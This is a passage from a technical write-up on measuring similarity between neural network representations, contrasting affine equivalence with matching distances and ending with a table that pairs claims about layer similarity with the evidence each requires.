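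These maps were fitted on J-lens vectors, so they don't determine ε between activations. When maps were fitted on activations, the rotation scored 0.81 and the general linear map scored 0.89. Both scores are possible even if some distances don't match.

### Affine equivalence or matching distances

*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) argues for treating two models as similar if an affine map takes one model's vectors close to the other's, because people often train linear classifiers on these vectors. Suppose x = My + b for every text, where x and y are the two models' vectors. Then a classifier with score w·x on the first model has an exact counterpart on the second, because w·x = (Mᵀw)·y + w·b. If My + b is only within distance δ of x, the two scores differ by at most ‖w‖δ. The paper proves a corresponding bound on the classifiers' output probabilities.

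A network that stretches one coordinate of the original's activations by a factor of 100 is equivalent to the original for linear classification, since any linear classifier on one has an equally accurate counterpart on the other. It would be wrong to infer from the large ε between them that one had lost information.

Affine similarity depends on the direction of the map, whereas the best rotation fits equally well both ways. If one model encodes brightness and colour and another encodes only brightness, an affine map can predict the second model's vectors from the first's, but not the reverse. This asymmetry helps to find missing features. In the earlier example, no affine map can recover from B whether a sentence is a question. The resulting error is small, so the researcher has to whiten A's vectors first or examine each direction in A's activation space separately to detect it.

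The paper's experiments suggest that restricting the map to a rotation may make little difference. They compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. On a paraphrase recognition task, differences in classifier output had a correlation of 0.71 with the affine error, 0.70 with Procrustes alignment and 0.24 with CKA. The rank correlations were only 0.31, 0.25 and 0.21, so a few unusual pairs may account for much of the apparent success.

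Other uses, such as clustering and searching for similar texts, depend on distances, and an affine map can change which texts are neighbours. Lampinen and colleagues note that the strength of a feature can also affect what a network learns next and how large a disturbance its behaviour can withstand. An affine standard ignores differences in both distance and feature strength.

Braun and colleagues calculated the expected loss of a two-layer linear network whose weights contain small random errors, and found that it rises with the sum of the squared activations and squared output weights. Among networks that solve the task perfectly, those with the smallest sum have the same hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection, so ε between them is 0. Networks can perform well on new data and tolerate noisy inputs without matching in this way. Matching distances between activation vectors may therefore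 indicate that training favoured solutions robust to weight errors in both networks, although the proof covers only linear networks.

The two standards suit different purposes, so it helps to report ε both before and after whitening. If ε is large before whitening and small afterwards, and the sample is large enough for whitening, the networks may support the same linear classifiers but give different results in a similarity search.

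### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Two layers place the sampled inputs at similar distances | A small relative ε, well below the shuffled baseline |
| They do so for other inputs of the same kind | An equivalence test on new inputs |
| A rotation relates the two layers | A small Procrustes gap on held-out inputs |
| Both layers carry a particular feature | A successful probe in each network, on inputs where the feature varies independently of others |
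| A direction carries the same information in both networks | A transferred probe that works on new inputs |
| A direction has the same effect in both networks | A transferred steering vector, compared with the receiver's own vector and a random one at an equal side effect |
| The layers are interchangeable | Little increase in loss after exchanging them |
| The networks compute the same function | The same outputs on a wide range of inputs, whatever ε is |
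| The networks use the same intermediate steps | Matching effects when researchers change corresponding activations at several layers |
| More capable networks converge in geometry | A relative ε that falls with capability by more than its shuffled baseline does |
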